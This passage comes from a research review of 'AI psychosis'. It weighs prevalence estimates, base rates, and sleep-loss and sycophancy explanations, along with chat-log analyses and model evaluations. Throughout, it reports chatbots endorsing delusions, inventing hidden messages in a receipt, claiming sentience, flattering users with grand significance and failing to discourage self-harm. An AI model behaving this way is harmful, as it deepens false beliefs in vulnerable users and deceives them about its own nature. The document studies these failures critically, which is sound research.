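Because participants answered everything at one time, the survey cannot show which came first. Suspicious or lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, or frequent use may make people more suspicious. Something else, such as insomnia or losing a job, could also lead to both. Separating these explanations would take a long-term study of the kind Hudon and Stip suggest.

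Simply comparing rates of psychosis between frequent and less frequent chatbot users could be misleading. In the survey, 47% of people who used chatbots several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. If psychosis occurred only in people at elevated risk and chatbots had no effect on it, frequent users would still become psychotic about 1.8 times as often as other users.

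### Estimates from outside the clinic

The largest numbers come from chatbot companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

The 0.07% figure counts signs in messages, not diagnoses, and it includes people who were ill long before they used ChatGPT. It also includes false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. If one user in 10,000 were in such an emergency and the detection system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, then among a million users it would flag at most 100 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI has not given its real error rate there, so the true share could be well below 0.07%. It could also be higher, since the system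 will miss people who show no obvious signs.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how many people develop AI psychosis each year. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it, without telling them the subject beforehand. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 close friends, relatives and colleagues, for a total of 623,400 people. That makes about one case per 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000. He treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

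Alexander tested the method by also asking readers how many people close to them were identical twins or named Michael. The answers came within about a tenth of a percentage point of the known rates, which is good evidence that 150 is a sensible number of people to assume per reader. The test doesn't show that readers can recognise psychosis in a friend, which is easier to miss than a name.

Alexander then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly enough and that seemed to fit:

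| What the reader reported | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor | 19 |
| No known risk factor; odd beliefs but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factor; now fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, bears directly on the claim that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Alexander used it to derive a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate rests on only six people, and nobody checked their medical histories any better than those in the newspaper stories. Alexander presents both his estimates as rough orders of magnitude, and they are best read that way.

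Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has counted conversations rather than people. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found that 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that they could have led the user to form false beliefs. Tangermann, in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, reported in Futurism that 1 in 1,300 conversations had "led to reality distortion", although he noted further down that the research concerned potential rather than confirmed harm.

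Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion, using signs such as a user acting on a false belief, and found it in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They consider this a minimum because people may act on a false belief without mentioning it to Claude. Neither figure is a rate of psychosis. The "severe" category covers made-up information as well as confirmed delusions, and the most common subject of potential distortion was what another person thought or felt. A woman who wrongly believes Claude's claim that her boyfriend is a narcissist has a distorted belief without being psychotic. One person can also account for dozens of conversations, so neither figure gives the share of users affected.

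### How much would happen by coincidence?

Many people would become psychotic while using chatbots even if chatbots had no effect. Estimating how many requires the rate from before chatbots existed. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, 800 million people would include about 213,000 new cases a year (176,000 to 254,000).

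This figure is rough because most of the studies came from Europe, rates varied greatly between places, and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of adults. But if one user in ten talks to a chatbot several times a day, as in Buck and Maheux's low-risk group, about 21,000 people a year would become psychotic during a period of frequent use by chance alone, so the Human Line Project's 414 cases, or even several thousand, are not by themselves evidence that psychosis has become more common.

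The calculation also does not show that the stories are coincidences. If frequent use doubled the risk, there would be another 21,000 cases a year, for a total of 42,000, and a journalist who found a few hundred of them could not tell that the risk had doubled.

At the background rate, about 166 of the friends, relatives and colleagues of Alexander's readers would be expected to develop psychosis each year from any cause, so it would not be surprising if a few had been using chatbots heavily at the time. OpenAI's 0.07% equals less than three years' worth of new cases at that rate. Psychotic illnesses often last much longer than that, so ChatGPT would probably have at least that many users with psychosis even if it were entirely harmless.

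The table puts the figures on a common scale, though they count different things.

| Source | What the figure counts | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients with AI psychosis, over 3.4 years | 13 |
| Petrova, on the Danish records | Psychiatric patients with delusions possibly worsened by a chatbot, over 2.8 years | 20 |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 |
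| Astral Codex Ten | People with AI psychosis, per year | 10 (loose) or 1 (strict) |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion | 48 |
| Jongsma and colleagues | Adults with a new psychotic disorder from any cause, per year | 26.6 |

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but the similarity is probably accidental. There is no reason to expect a share of hospital patients over several years to match a share of users or messages in a week.

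A rise in the overall rate of psychosis since 2022 would be more informative than any of these counts. The studies that Jongsma and colleagues combined appeared before 2018, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the rate has risen since 2022. A small rise would also be hard to detect. If Alexander's strict estimate were correct and none of those cases would have occurred without chatbots, the rate would rise from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, well within the margin of error. Differences in method affect the measured rate more than that, since studies based on population registers found much higher rates of some disorders than studies that counted people arriving at clinics.

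Torous's observation that the expected wave of patients never reached his clinics is therefore evidence against a large effect, such as a doubling of psychosis in the whole population, but not against a small one. A small effect could still harm many people, since one extra case per 100,000 users a year would mean 8,000 extra cases a year among 800 million users. It would be easiest to detect in a national register that counted cases the same way before and after 2022, especially among young adults, who are the most likely to develop psychosis and among the heaviest chatbot users.

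## Do a chatbot's replies strengthen a delusion, or only echo it?

Chatbot use could contribute to psychosis through what the chatbot says or through how much the person uses it. In the first case, a user describes a strange belief, the chatbot confirms it, and the user returns more certain. In the second, the user talks to the chatbot so late at night and for so much of the day that they lose sleep and see less of other people.

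A chatbot can add new details to a belief as well as repeat it. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt for Chinese food. It agreed that the receipt needed a forensic analysis, then reported references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. The man already suspected a hidden message, but ChatGPT supplied details that he could take as evidence. It is harder to establish whether such replies make people more certain than they would have become anyway.

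### Lost sleep and company

Good experimental evidence supports the behaviour route in the case of sleep. In *Disrupting Sleep*, Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2017) limited 68 volunteers with no psychiatric illness to four hours' sleep a night for three nights, and compared this with a week in which the same people slept normally. According to the review *Sleep and schizophrenia*, sleep loss increased hallucinations, paranoia and disorganised thinking, largely by making people feel worse and worry more. These effects did not amount to a psychotic episode. But *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*, a review of studies in which healthy people stayed awake for one to eleven days, found that symptoms moved closer to psychosis the longer people went without sleep.

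The evidence about social contact is less direct. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems. The title gives the main finding. If people find their friends more tiring after talking to a flattering chatbot, they may see less of the friends who would question a strange idea, though the experiment did not test for delusions.

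If chatbot use triggers an episode by changing someone's behaviour, it is a cause even if the chatbot's words hardly matter. A student might talk to a chatbot about her novel until four every morning and become manic, although it never tells her anything false. If she would otherwise have slept and stayed well, her chatbot use caused the episode. A video game might have had the same effect, but the chatbot use would still be the cause in her case. Whether the harm comes from the chatbot's words or from lost sleep matters for prevention, because a less flattering chatbot would have helped her only if it also got her to bed earlier.

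Sleep loss alone does not fit the reported cases well. Many involve grandiose delusions and few involve hallucinations, but the volunteers in Reeve's experiment had more hallucinations and no significant change in grandiosity. Mania caused by lack of sleep could explain the grandiosity. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) think both routes may operate together.

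### A delusion shared with a machine

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people in a close relationship. According to *Speaking to no one*, one person in the classical cases usually had more influence than the other, and the pair had little contact with anyone who might have corrected them.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a user and a chatbot can get into a loop. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it in fluent, confident language. The user writes back with more conviction, and because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, its next reply supports the suspicion more strongly. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be more dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and for people with few others to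 talk to.

The comparison has limits. The loop can work without the chatbot believing anything, and chatbots often back down too readily when a user challenges them, which a deluded relative would be unlikely to do. A user who begins to doubt can therefore get a different answer quite easily, but the chatbot offers almost no resistance until then.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations between two copies of the model GPT-4o-mini. One played a person discussing a worrying event at work, whose level of paranoia varied across conversations. The other played a chatbot with one of six attitudes, from encouraging paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no human took part, the simulations provide evidence about how a language model adapts to paranoid text but little about how a person would respond.

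### How a rational user could be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. An ideal Bayesian starts with a probability that a claim is true and changes it by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants.

Here is one round of their model, with their numbers and an invented story. A woman wonders whether her employer is spying on her. It isn't, but she starts at 50%. Small facts about her workplace can look suspicious or innocent. Each has a 60% chance of looking suspicious if the employer is spying and a 40% chance if it is not. She tells the chatbot that she suspects spying, and it replies with a suspicious fact. She assumes it picked the fact impartially, so she calculates:

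- Spying, and a suspicious fact: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- No spying, and a suspicious fact: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

Spying accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50 total, so she now considers it 60% likely. A second suspicious fact would raise that to 69%, and twelve in a row would raise it past 99%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot would have been just as willing to mention an innocent fact.

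The chatbot can mislead her using only true facts. In the model, it chooses between two facts in each round. Even though the employer is innocent, at least one of the two will look suspicious 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A chatbot that chose at random would mention a suspicious fact only 40% of the time, so one that picks facts to support her suspicion gives her a distorted sample.

If she says instead that the employer is probably innocent, the same chatbot looks for reassuring facts. In the model, the probability that she voices a view equals her confidence in it. With these numbers, once she is more than about 71% confident that the employer is spying, a truthful but fully sycophantic chatbot is more likely to give her a suspicious fact than a reassuring one. The conversation then tends to move her further from the truth, whereas an impartial chatbot would tend to move her back toward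 it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered the user and could make things up. It happened less often, but still happened, when the chatbot could state only true facts.

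Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic also did better, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them because it was harder to detect than constant flattery. Real people may do worse than these informed users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment, planned for 2,800 participants, in which people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Warnings changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

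The simulations show that someone can become certain of a false idea without reasoning badly, but not how often this happens to patients. Few people would start out believing there was an even chance they had invented a force-field vest, and in the model a more sceptical starting point makes false certainty rarer. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot, and would give up her belief if the evidence went against it. A delusion persists despite such evidence, so the model better explains how someone could become convinced of a false idea than why they stay convinced when their family objects.

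It may therefore fit previously healthy people best. Augustin and colleagues suggest that these people's vulnerability could have more to do with ordinary tendencies, such as favouring evidence for what they already believe, than with the disordered thinking typical of psychosis.

### Experiments that measured belief

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was three even numbers, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them more sequences that fitted the true rule, and they rated their confidence in their guess from 0 to 100.

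| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Instructed to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Instructed to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 without instructions to confirm people's guesses had much the same effect as a chatbot with them. Every sequence was a true example of the rule, so this is also evidence that selected truths can mislead. But the rise in confidence was small, and most of the gap between GPT-5.1 and the random sequences came from the random sequences greatly reducing people's confidence in wrong guesses. The task was also a number puzzle that took about five minutes, and people had little at stake in it.

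*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes an experiment closer to real life, in which 800 people discussed a personal conflict with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Batista and Griffiths's summary, the sycophantic version left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The other version was instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it.

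These experiments show that a chatbot can change how sure people are of ordinary beliefs. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with delusions, because trying to make someone delusional would be unethical. Researchers have instead studied past conversations.

### What harmed users and their chatbots wrote

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project. The researchers used a language model to label the messages for 28 features. In a test sample, its labels matched the majority label from human raters about 78% of the time.

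Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient in all but one of the logs. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. Four users felt they had supernatural powers, and three felt someone was watching them. One person started out writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

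The two routes may also be linked. In the logs, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They also lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. If such messages keep people talking, the chatbot's words contribute to the lost sleep too. But people who are already infatuated may simply write more.

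Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used 390,447 messages from the same collection to study who was influencing whom. A language model labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. A version that let chatbots influence users fitted the data significantly better than one in which users influenced chatbots but not the reverse.

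The table gives the estimated strength of each kind of influence in log-odds, where 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of a delusional message and 1.1 triples them.

| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Immediate strength | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on the same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
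| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker but was the stronger of the two after about two turns. The largest cumulative effect was that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. This makes sense, since the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, including any early endorsement of the delusion.

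The result is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo delusions, because a chatbot that only echoed would depend on the user to keep the delusion going. But it is weaker evidence about users than it might seem, because the largest figure describes what chatbots wrote. The chatbot's earlier statements and the user's own earlier statements had about equal influence on what the user wrote.

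Even that influence may not be causal. In the analysis, a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for what the user had already written. Suppose a man who has barely slept hints that his phone is listening to him, but the labelling system does not count the hint as a delusion. The chatbot spells the idea out, and he then states it outright. This would appear in the model as the chatbot's influence, although he might have written the same sentence whatever it replied. An experiment could test this by randomly giving some users a neutral reply at that point.

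The labels add more uncertainty. When the language model labelled a user's message delusional, human raters agreed only about two thirds of the time, and the labels do not measure how firmly the person believed what they wrote. With so many messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant, so the better fit does not by itself mean that the influence was large.

The choice of participants also limits the result, since these 19 people shared their conversations because they felt that chatbots had harmed them. The sample leaves out users who received the same endorsements and dismissed them, and any whom a chatbot talked out of a delusion. The logs would look the same even if only one user in a thousand reacted as these people did. Among people who become delusional, the study therefore gives some support to the claim that chatbots worsen delusions and to the idea of a chatbot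 as co-author. It doesn't show how many of them would have stayed well without a chatbot.

### Do newer chatbots give safer replies?

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. They wrote 79 prompts that expressed psychotic symptoms, such as suspiciousness or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary prompts of similar length and style. Clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version had produced it.

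The study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. For the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for ordinary ones. They were 14 times as high for GPT-4o and 9 times as high for GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto overlap widely, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 Auto was safer than GPT-4o.

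Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the result for GPT-5 Auto as "nine times the rate", but the figure is nine times the odds. If 5% of replies to ordinary prompts were inappropriate, nine times the odds would mean about 32% for psychotic prompts, and forty-three times the odds would mean about 69%. The 32% figure is roughly six times the rate for ordinary prompts.

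Each of these prompts stood alone, whereas the conversations that worry psychiatrists can last for weeks. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. It took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 harmed users and, at each user message, had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing delusions, claiming sentience and encouraging self-harm.

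When the researchers ran newer models and GPT-4o on the same excerpts, the rate of delusion-related behaviour, which covers endorsing delusions and claiming sentience, was 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4. The rate in the original replies was 86%, even though GPT-4o had written most of them. Comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure would overstate the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. Other models did much worse than GPT-5.4, with rates of 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

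Longer conversations made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal users rose from 30% to 41%. Tests with single prompts could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is after weeks of conversation. But the added messages contain the old chatbot's delusional replies, and a newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point.

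Both tests measured what chatbots write rather than how it affects the people who read it. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A chatbot could score very well by politely disagreeing with a man who believes his phone is spying on him, but he might remain just as convinced or switch to a chatbot that agrees with him.
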